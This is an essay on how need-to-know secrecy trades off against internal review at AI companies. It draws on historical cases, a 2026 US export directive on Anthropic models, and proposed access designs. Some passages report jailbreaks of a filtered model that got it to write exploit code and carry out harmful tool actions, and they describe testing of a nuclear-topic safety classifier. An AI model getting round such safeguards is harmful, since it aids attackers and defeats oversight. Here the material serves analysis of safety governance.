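Within a decade, the same government had suffered serious harm from sharing too little and then from sharing too much, and correcting the first error contributed to the second. These events don't show where the right balance lies, because each reform responded to the latest failure. But the government kept Directive 501 in force rather than return to the old system, and the 2011 order aimed to support sharing as well as security.

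Sharing more information was also not enough to prevent failures. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit, although his father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him. President Obama concluded that the agencies had collected and shared enough information but had failed to connect it. Anthropic had a similar problem with its cyber tests, where the evidence of real break-ins was in transcripts that nobody had read.

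An AI company should find it easier to correct such mistakes, because its safety teams have the same chief executive and are subject to the same laws. But it may still restrict access too much if its first scandal is a leak.

### The warning before Challenger

In 1986, NASA failed to act on a vital warning even though no secrecy rule restricted it. On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the boosters' joints. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

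In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure can stop people from seeing or understanding a danger. At NASA, each level of review condensed the evidence for the level above, so doubts tended to disappear. The officials who heard the engineers' objections didn't pass them on to the people with the final say. Vaughan argues that the officials were following NASA's reporting rules, because Thiokol had withdrawn its objection. The presidential commission on the accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion.

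The participants could have used their existing data better. They concentrated on the flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The commission later added the flights without damage. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was

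C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626,

or about 1 in 300. The pattern was visible only to someone who also looked at the uneventful flights. An AI company that shows other teams only its most alarming transcripts could hide a pattern in the same way.

The Challenger disaster is also a reason not to blame need-to-know rules for every missed error. Even if every OpenAI employee could read every file, the company's Safety Advisory Group would still depend on what staff chose to pass on.

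### Secrecy inside bioweapons programmes

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes with those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She finds that success depended less on documents and materials than on practical knowledge, which specialists develop and pass on by working together. Secrecy hindered this by separating people who needed to learn from each other and making it harder to recruit experts or consult them when something went wrong.

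If state programmes struggled even with written instructions, a thief with one leaked protocol will probably struggle too, which is partly good news for a company that wants to restrict its results. But a model that can answer follow-up questions may supply some of the missing practical knowledge, so the lack of it could be a weaker barrier than those programmes suggest.

An AI company's safety teams also depend on practical knowledge, so secrecy could slow them down for the same reasons it slowed weapons makers. The comparison is not exact, because much of the difficulty in biology comes from handling living material, while an engineer can rerun a software test in minutes.

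In a harsher example from the Soviet programme, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, and officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, identified at least 66 deaths, mostly among people who had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility. The KGB had confiscated hospital records. If doctors had known that the bacteria were in the air, they would have known whom to treat first.

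Officials in Sverdlovsk were covering up an illegal programme, which is much worse than applying an ordinary need-to-know rule. But the case supports the fourth prediction, that secrets are kept after the reasons for them have gone. The meat story was not needed to protect a weapon design, yet officials in Moscow kept to it until President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

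### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

On 1 June 2017, Jann Horn, a security researcher at Google, told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in their processors. The flaws, later called Spectre and Meltdown, let a program read data it shouldn't have been able to, such as another program's passwords. Hundreds of millions of computers were vulnerable, and a fix would require changes to operating systems as well as chips. The companies agreed to keep the flaws secret while they prepared the fixes, a practice known as an embargo.

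Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, described the effects at a conference in August 2018, eWeek reported. Companies that distribute Linux normally work on security problems together. This time, Intel told several of them separately and didn't let them talk to one another, so each developed its own solution. Intel relented in the last week of December, after developers pleaded with it. It had left out some distributors entirely, including the volunteer project Debian.

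Intel used something close to originator control, because the company whose product had the flaw decided who could discuss it. Kroah-Hartman was one of the people Intel had frustrated, but what happened after the embargo makes his complaint credible. Once developers could argue in public, they criticised Intel's proposed fix for one form of Spectre, and Linux adopted a faster method from Google instead. In January, Intel also had to tell customers to stop installing a chip update that was making computers restart unexpectedly.

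Microsoft's January update for some versions of Windows 7 protected against Meltdown but accidentally let any program read and change all of the computer's memory, which was worse than the original flaw. Ulf Frisk, an independent researcher, described the mistake in March. More reviewers might have caught it sooner, though it could also have gone unnoticed in an ordinary update.

The embargo kept the flaws out of the news for 216 days, even though many companies knew about them. It ended six days before the planned date, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux and worked out what they were for. There was no sign that criminals had used the flaws before then. The secrecy therefore gave defenders time, but they lost some of it because of limits on what they could discuss with each other.

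This case applies to AI companies better than the wartime ones do. The people kept apart were modern software engineers repairing a shared weakness, much like a biology team and a cyber team whose filters can be bypassed in the same way. The engineers already knew the dangerous details, so letting them compare fixes would have revealed little to anyone who didn't. An AI company can apply the same reasoning when two teams hold separate records of one fault. The main difference is that rival firms have commercial reasons to withhold their work from each other, and teams within a company mostly don't.

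### The leaks that never happened

These cases make restriction look bad partly because of how they became known. A disaster such as Challenger leads to an inquiry that can demand documents, but when a restriction stops a leak, nobody investigates and usually nobody knows that it worked.

Suppose that investigators publicly document half of all serious failures to share information, but only one in 200 of the leaks that restrictions prevent. Even if restrictions prevented ten leaks for each failure they caused, the public record would show ten failures for every prevented leak. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why counting famous cases can't settle whether failures to share outnumber prevented leaks.

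Some real leaks also stay hidden for a long time. George Koval, a Soviet spy, worked at Oak Ridge as a health physics officer, monitoring radiation across the site. The public learned of his spying only in 2007, when Russia honoured him. His case weakens the argument for giving safety staff wide access, because his own wide access came from his safety job.

Secret organisations also keep fewer records of their own mistakes. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 6*, Groves recalls that he preferred to put nothing on paper because written records were a security hazard. That habit makes it harder to learn what his rules prevented and what problems they caused.

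Statistics on a whole programme avoid the problem of picking dramatic cases. The Nuclear Museum reports that the Manhattan Project had 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries between January 1943 and June 1945, about 62% below the level in private industry. So compartmentalisation did not make the project unusually dangerous overall. But these figures leave out near misses, so they can't show whether Oak Ridge came close to a nuclear accident.

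The bias also runs partly the other way, because missed chances to catch an error often go unrecorded too. Oak Ridge nearly became such a case, and it is well known largely because Feynman told the story.

Comparing results before and after a change in access is less prone to selection bias than listing disasters, but many other things can change at the same time, as they did when the Los Alamos computing group's output rose. The August 2001 refusal provides a different kind of evidence, because the commission could compare what officials did with what the rules allowed. An AI company could do the same without waiting for a disaster by checking a random sample of its own refusals against its rules.

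## When a government decides who may know

A company that restricts a result can reverse its decision, and its staff can argue for that. When a government sets the limit, the company may be unable to give anyone else access and may never learn the reason for the limit. US law has restricted information about nuclear weapons in this way since the 1940s. In June 2026, the US government also limited access to two of Anthropic's models, excluding some of the company's own employees.

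### Information that is secret from the start

Under the executive order on classified information, something becomes secret when an official decides that it should. Nuclear weapons information needs no such decision. The Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, defines a category called Restricted Data, which includes the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. The government interprets the Act to mean that information in this category is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who thought of it, until the government declassifies it.

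The courts have never settled how far this applies to private work. In 1979, the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material.

If an AI model worked out a correct detail of a nuclear weapon's design, its answer might be Restricted Data even though no official had ever seen it. The company's testers might not be able to tell whether the answer was correct, because the facts they would need to grade it are secret too. A company can hire specialists to write and grade questions about biology, but it depends on the government to do this for nuclear weapons.

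Anthropic therefore went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear arsenal. In April 2024, NNSA experts began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. They also looked at whether people could misuse the models to develop weapons. The work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Neither side seems to have published the models' scores.

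### A filter built from a shareable list

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons rather than about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let the company see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as harmful or harmless.

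The two sides then had to check the classifier without the NNSA handing over classified material or Anthropic exposing its users' conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the agency and generated hundreds of artificial ones. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

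In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures reveal the mix of prompts. If a fraction x of them were harmful, the classifier's mistakes made up 5.2% of x, and they also made up 3.8% of the whole test, so

x = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. In a set of 300, about 219 would be harmful and about 81 harmless. The classifier would have missed 11 of the harmful ones. Even with no mistakes on the 81 harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%.

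That uncertainty matters because real conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. The classifier would then raise about 100 false alarms for every real case it caught. Anthropic saw false alarms in actual use when events in the Middle East prompted people to discuss nuclear weapons. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of the news.

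The classifier also caught deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Keeping them uninformed made the evidence better because they couldn't adjust their prompts to trigger or evade it.

The arrangement is a good example of sharing only what a safeguard needs. It has the same weakness as the unexplained safety rules the colonel wanted at Oak Ridge, since Anthropic's engineers may not recognise a warning sign that isn't on the list. The NNSA can correct a wrong label, but if it considers a sign too secret to share, the classifier can't be trained on it and Anthropic has no way to know that it is missing.

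### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two were the same model, as were the later 5.1 pair. Fable 5 was the filtered public version, and Mythos 5 was for a small group of vetted partners working on cyber defence.

The company's relations with the government were already poor. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without needing a threat.

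On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. At 5:21 pm the next day, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Export-control law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to that person's country, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the US.

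Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for every customer, including Americans. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) lists the National Security Agency among the users affected.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Reuters later saw a copy, and its report, carried by the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), shows that Lutnick did cite the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. A Bloomberg report on the letter, carried by News Times (2026), says Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions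 were necessary. The accounts are compatible if the letter named the people the government feared but not the fault they could exploit, which an engineer would need to know to repair a filter.

Officials give a different account of who failed to listen. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that failed. An official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Another source said Anthropic initially held that the problem wasn't real, though a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. If the official was right about the government's systems, the government had a reason to say little, because a detailed explanation could have shown attackers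 which systems were weak.

The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had also advised companies for years that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. The head of the department's export-control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reports. Such a review might have shown that the order would interrupt the NSA's work.

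### Who got access back, and when

The government restored access in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Customers | Anthropic's foreign-national employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for vetted partners | No nationality limit on either model |
| 12 June | Neither model | Neither model |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 approved for more than 100 US institutions, including their foreign employees | Mythos 5 allowed, Fable 5 still barred |
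| 30 June | Controls lifted on both; Fable 5 returns to the public on 1 July | No nationality limit on either model |

The letter of 26 June came with a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes the release as the start of a new regime in which the government controls who gets frontier models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

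During those two weeks, Anthropic examined Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. It trained a new filter that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong.

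Anthropic does not seem to have published how many of its safety staff lost access or what work they had to stop. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* notes that many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals. The best evidence of how staff reacted comes from messages seen by the New York Times and reported by NDTV. Management's explanation changed several times. Some staff heard that foreign companies could have gained access, and others that someone had found a serious security flaw. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee asked. Nearly a week after the order, many still didn't know the reason for it.

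Access to the models returned in an odd order. From 26 to 30 June, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, the filtered version that Amazon had jailbroken. Such an engineer therefore could not check whether a repair to Fable 5's filters worked, despite having access to the more dangerous model. Lutnick may have been dealing with one model at a time, but the resulting access had little to do with how dangerous each model was or who needed it.

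The directive controlled the models but not Anthropic's evaluation results. A foreign employee could presumably still read a transcript from before 12 June. But a foreign elicitation specialist who doubted a score could not rerun the test, and a foreign alignment researcher could not examine the model's internals.

### Why nationality is a poor test of need

The government's own rule for secrets requires a person to be eligible for the information and to need it, but the June directive tested only eligibility. An American accountant at Anthropic therefore passed, while a foreign engineer who repaired jailbreaks failed. The test didn't separate people by where they came from either, because permanent residents count as US persons. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* describes a false rumour that a prominent researcher had lost access. He was exempt because he held a green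 card, but a colleague doing the same work on a temporary visa could be barred.

The rule also excluded people outside the company who had already found problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a 9 June post in which Xander Davies of Britain's AISI said that, within hours of getting access to Fable 5, the institute's testers had a jailbreak that produced malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, he said, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps with tools. The testers were foreign nationals, so the order stopped them from continuing to look for the kind of weakness that worried Washington.

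Nationality has some bearing on risk. A foreign intelligence service may find it easier to put pressure on someone whose family lives under its control, and a company can check a passport much faster than it can investigate a person's life. But a nationality rule also reduces the number of reviewers. In the earlier example, each of 45 reviewers had a 10% chance of finding an error and a 0.1% chance of leaking the result in a year. If the rule removes 15 of them, the chance that everyone misses the error rises from 0.9% to 4.2%, while the chance of a leak in a year falls from 4.4% to 3.0%.

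When a leak and a missed error are equally harmful, removing those 15 people is worthwhile only if each is at least 2.4 times as likely to leak as the others. That could be true of someone with close ties to a hostile government, but it is much less plausible for every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries. If a leak is ten times as harmful as a missed error, a list of 45 is too long anyway, but the company would still do better to remove the people who contribute least.

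A rule that kept foreigners out of wartime Los Alamos would have excluded the spy Klaus Fuchs, but also Geoffrey Taylor, whose warning changed the bomb's design. Nationality rules also would not have stopped Ames, Manning, Snowden or Teixeira, who were all Americans.

US arms-export rules already allow a finer test than nationality. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points to a provision that lets employers screen people for "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business ties there, rather than bar them from defence information for their nationality alone. The article also says the government's concern is legitimate, because a biological, nuclear or cyber evaluation could release controlled information to whoever runs it. The arms rules set a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals, so a company might have to keep them out of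 some weapons tests, though they could still do other work with the model.

A broad ban can also backfire, as the fifth prediction suggests. A source quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warns that a blunt restriction can slow fixes to software flaws, split teams and push people into less visible workarounds. An American engineer could easily run a prompt for a foreign colleague and read out the answer. There is no public evidence that anyone at Anthropic did this.

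### The NSA's unpublicised scrutiny

The June order was public, but *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published in Axios on 6 December 2026, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. The article says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". It doesn't name the models or explain what was wrong with them. The account comes from one outlet and identifies none of its sources.

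VandeHei also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The talks had been under way since the summer and stayed secret for months.

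In their own statement on the cryptographic weaknesses, quoted in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies said they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". This confirms close contact over publication, but not the request to pause or the rejected models.

If the account is right, the company's managers can't enforce a pause without telling researchers which subject to avoid, and that instruction suggests the subject is promising. If they tell only a few people, someone else may start the same work by accident. A government can reveal less by wording its request broadly, but a broad request also stops harmless research.

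Secrecy can also leave other companies unaware of faults in their own models. When a government secretly rejects one company's model for a fault that other models share, the decision can't prompt the other companies to look for it unless officials warn them privately. By contrast, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted a search at Anthropic. VandeHei regards the government's handling of the encryption problem as smart and proactive, and officials may give such private warnings, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

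### What government testers tell the companies

Neither CAISI nor AISI seems to have published a rule on what a company gets back after a test that uses secret material. The known cases vary widely. The NNSA gave Anthropic a usable list of warning signs and checked hundreds of labels. The public has seen only Anthropic's report that CAISI's tests of Fable 5's safeguards reached a favourable conclusion, though Anthropic may have received much more in private.

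The difference matters most when the test result is bad. Suppose a government tester tries 100 secret prompts against a filter and tells the company only that eight got through. The company knows the filter has a fault but not where. It can make the filter stricter everywhere, but that would block many legitimate users and might still miss the eight prompts. Anthropic's repair in June caused more false alarms even though its engineers knew exactly which technique they were trying to stop.

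After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, advance copies of its threat reports, and staff to work beside government testers. The announcement includes no commitment from the government to explain a failed test or the evidence behind an order. Working side by side may help, since a tester who can't share a prompt can sometimes still tell engineers that they are looking in the wrong place.

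Governments can also lose access to the models. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, though comparable American organisations did. It was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute until launch. Anthropic hasn't publicly explained the decision. It may have been a single exception, and AISI tested OpenAI's Astra before release at about the same time. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, called the decision a worrying precedent and said AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right about capacity, Anthropic gave up some of the best available help in finding its own mistakes.

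Governments have a strong case for secrecy when they know things the companies don't. The NNSA knows which facts would help someone build a nuclear bomb, and it can't prove that to an uncleared engineer without revealing some of them. Intelligence agencies may know what a particular foreign group is trying to do, and explaining how they know could expose the source.

That case was weaker in June, because the evidence came from Amazon's researchers and not from a spy or a weapons laboratory. Once Anthropic had the report, it tested the claim and found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and that at least eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The government could reasonably reply that a jailbreak of Fable 5 still mattered, since a technique that works on an easy task might later work on a harder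 one. But both sides could argue about the same evidence, and Anthropic could build a filter against a technique it had seen. Anthropic could not have argued about the evidence or built such a filter if the report had been classified and nobody at the company had been cleared to read it.

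## Ways to restrict details and keep review

Within the limits a government sets, a company can still hide a laboratory plan without hiding the test that produced it. Several designs are meant to do this, most of them borrowed from intelligence agencies. Each counters some but not all of the five predicted effects of need-to-know. None removes the limit in the first prediction, because every design gives some people access, and a malicious person with access can still leak the details.

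### One report in several versions

One method is to write a single full account and mark each paragraph with the group that may read it. An editor or a program then produces a version for each group. US agencies already mark classified documents paragraph by paragraph. Intelligence analysts often add a "tearline", below which they restate the finding in terms they can share more widely. An AI company could let a few reviewers read everything, show its safety teams transcripts with the hazardous steps removed, and give all staff the verdict, the scores and the test conditions.

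This helps most with the second and fifth predictions. Staff have less reason to refuse a colleague's request when they have a safe version ready to share, and the colleague has less reason to bypass the rules if they can get that version in a minute.

The public and private versions of a report can both be accurate and still leave different impressions. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, working from the private figures, calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator. Someone who read only the public version would have assumed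 the speedup was comfortably below two.

An editor can also remove a whole passage when a less detailed version would be enough. According to The Next Web, Claude objected in its review of the same report that Anthropic had removed an entire incident, which Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published a more general account, and Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair. To avoid this, a company could require editors to try writing a harmless version of a passage before cutting it.

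Unlike a redaction, an omission leaves no visible mark in a report. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied substantially on private evidence. METR notes in its updated review that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, and that METR did not assess whether omitting the private evidence was appropriate. To find omissions, a reviewer needs a list of everything the company tested.

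### A catalogue and a right of appeal

A catalogue lists every result, including those the reader can't open. The intelligence agencies' version comes from Directive 501, which separates "discovery", or learning that information exists, from access to its contents. Agencies must make their holdings discoverable to authorised staff unless they get an exemption. Analysts must look for the information their work needs and request it. The agency that holds it can refuse only on limited grounds, such as danger to a source. Unresolved disputes go to more senior officials and ultimately to the Director of National Intelligence.

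A catalogue is the most direct answer to the third prediction. In the earlier example, biology testers found a fault in software that the cyber team also used, and filed it where the cyber team couldn't see it. A catalogue entry for the fault could give the software's name, the date, the owner and the words "affects scores". The cyber team would find the entry by searching for the software's name, without learning anything about biology.

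The right of appeal addresses the second prediction, but only weakly if the holder still carries the blame for a leak. Before, a holder compared the credit for sharing, r, with the expected blame, qD. Let a be the chance that a refused colleague appeals and wins, and let R be how unpleasant it is for the holder to lose. The holder now gains from sharing when

r + aR > qD.

Suppose the holder gets no credit for sharing, the chance of a leak is 1 in 1,000, and losing a job over a leak is 1,000 times as bad as losing an appeal. Then the holder's expected harm from sharing (qD) equals the harm from losing an appeal (R), and refusing is still safer unless the colleague is certain to win. An appeals panel that takes over the decision should therefore also take the blame for any leak, which reduces D to zero for the holder. A cautious holder could then pass a difficult request to the panel instead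 of refusing it. A missed deadline should count as a refusal and send the request to the panel automatically. The government's declassification backlog shows what happens when agencies can block a request by not replying.

Catalogue entries can also reveal sensitive information. The title of Anthropic's lattice paper gave away its main result, so entries should use fixed fields instead of descriptive titles. Even then, a sudden run of new biology entries would suggest to an observant employee that a test had found something. The most sensitive results may need an exemption from the catalogue, which brings back the original problem for those results. Someone other than the result's holder should approve each exemption.

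A catalogue also achieves nothing if nobody searches it, just as nobody had read the transcripts of Claude's break-ins. An AI agent that can read every entry but not the underlying results could compare new entries with each team's work and alert the team to a likely match. It could reveal far less than an agent with access to the results.

### A standing pool of reviewers

A company can also choose a pool of reviewers in advance from every safety team and give them access to all the categories. Nobody then has to guess who will need a particular result, and the team that produced it can't refuse to share it with them. The pool therefore addresses the second and third predictions without anyone having to request access.

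Suppose that six teams each lend three reviewers, and each team is good at finding a different kind of error. For every result, a program picks one person from each team to read it. Each of the 18 reviewers sees about a third of the results, so a spy among them would see only that third instead of everything. But because no reviewer sees every result, a pattern that runs across several tests is harder to notice.

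Members of the internal pool are still obvious targets for a foreign intelligence service, as the Soviet spy in Oak Ridge's radiation monitoring team showed. Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries use with outside auditors, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, and on-site rooms where people can read documents but not take them away. These would suit an internal pool equally well.

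A less obvious weakness is that reviewers may be unable to share what they find. Suppose a cyber specialist in the pool reads a biology transcript and recognises a fault that is also ruining her own team's scores. Under Bell and LaPadula's rule, she can't write about it in any file that her team can open. Mentioning it informally would also break the rule, but if she keeps quiet, the fault goes uncorrected. The pool therefore needs the power to release short notes that leave out the restricted details, perhaps with the agreement of a second member from a different team.

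Members also need time to review, because their managers will judge them on their regular work. If they skim every document, the pool adds leak risk with little benefit. Fixed terms and a share of the working week set aside for reviewing would help.

### Restrictions that run out

The fourth prediction was that compartments would multiply and outlast their purpose. If each compartment has an expiry date, its restrictions lapse unless someone renews them.

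Suppose a company creates 40 restrictions a month and reviews all of them every quarter. If it never lifts any, it will have 960 after two years, and reviewers will probably start approving renewals in bulk. If half of them lapse at each review, the number to review levels off at about 240, which is few enough for reviewers to look at each case properly.

An event tied to the reason for secrecy is a better trigger for lifting a restriction than a date alone, since a software flaw may be harmless within weeks while a biological method can become more dangerous with time. A restriction on an exploit could end some weeks after the maintainers release a fix, and one on a test question could end for the training team when the company retires the test. A restriction on harmful output could end for colleagues once poorly filtered public models can produce the same thing. To use these triggers, whoever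 imposes a restriction has to record the reason for it.

It would be reckless to release a result like a corrected pathogen protocol automatically when its restriction expires. Instead, someone who didn't impose the restriction should decide whether to renew it, and should have to explain in writing why it still applies. This is slower than automatic release and easier to turn into a formality. The reviewer also has an incentive to renew, because nobody gets blamed for another quarter of secrecy. Expiry therefore works best for the large middle group of results, such as old scores and elicitation methods, whose release would do little harm.

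### Access with a price

JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed a different approach in *Horizontal Integration* (2004). Agencies would measure the risk of giving out information, decide how much risk to accept, and share as much as that limit allows. Each access would use tokens. One token could represent the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance read one document on a screen for one day. A printed copy, longer access or a more sensitive document would require more tokens.

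In an AI company, one token could let an average employee read an edited transcript on screen for a day. If a leak of the full transcript would be 50 times as harmful, reading it for a day would take 50 tokens, and keeping a copy for 30 days would take 1,500. A team with 1,000 tokens a month could read 20 full transcripts for a day each but couldn't keep a copy of one for the whole month.

JASON's scheme is the most thorough answer to the second prediction. In the earlier example, fear of blame led a holder to refuse to share something worth 20 to the company, although the expected harm from sharing it was 1. Under the scheme, the colleague spends 1 in tokens and doesn't need a holder's agreement. Unspent tokens show that a company is sharing less than it decided was safe, which exposes excessive caution that usually goes unseen. The scheme should also reduce workarounds, because the approved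 route is quick.

The token prices depend on numbers that nobody has. Grimes's estimates of how often people leak differ by a factor of about 60 between the PRISM and FBI cases. Token pricing also treats many small risks as equal to one enormous risk with the same expected harm. A company might accept 10,000 low-risk readings of old scores and still refuse a single reading of a pathogen protocol, so it would need an absolute limit on the worst material. A spy could also spend tokens like any other employee, and a patient one could buy harmless pieces and put them together.

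The agencies do not appear to have adopted the tokens. A company could still use a simpler version, with a short list of how many tokens each kind of access requires, set so that reading on a screen is easy, copying is hard and permanent access is rare. Under almost any such list, Manning's bulk copying of cables would have required far too many tokens, while an analyst who needed one cable could still have obtained it.

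### Outsiders who read the redacted parts

Employees depend on the company for their jobs, so they may hesitate to say it is hiding too much. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), an outside reviewer of a Risk Report gets almost the whole text. Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and a footnote rules out redacting something merely because it is sensitive or might leak.

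The reviewer then publishes a judgement of the evidence and the reasoning. The reviewer also assesses how extensive the redactions in the public version are, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them are sound, whether they strike a fair balance with the public's interest in knowing, and whether the hidden material matters to any disagreement. The reviewer can't reveal the hidden material. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic.

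Anthropic has to arrange such a review only when the report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Redactions are significant if they keep readers of the public version from meaningfully judging whether the company is right about the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

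So no biology result, however alarming, makes outside review compulsory by itself. The Trust has been able to demand a review since April 2026, but it had not done so by mid-August, according to The Next Web. The reviews so far have been voluntary, including METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts.

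A late review can change less. Under the policy, the reviewer receives the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, when the chief executive has already approved it. Anthropic then asks for comments within 30 days. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published it. But a late review can still correct the public record. After METR criticised the February report, Anthropic planned changes to the public text, and METR published one review of the original and another of the planned revision.

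Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved towards placing reviewers inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, but gives each one access to some internal resources "based on what each evaluation needs". This is a need-to-know rule for reviewers, so it should lead them to make fewer unforeseen discoveries, as such rules usually do. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes advice from outside experts optional and doesn't provide for anyone to review redactions.

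Publication terms vary as much as access does. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations at OpenAI, is sending a team of six for four months to study whether models might secretly work against their developers.

| Review | What the reviewer could see | What the company could remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, on Anthropic's August report | The internal Risk Report | Anything, including the whole review; it removed nothing |
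| METR, on the pace of research at Anthropic | The private Risk Report and extensive other data | Any non-public information, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had cut something and whether its findings depended on it |
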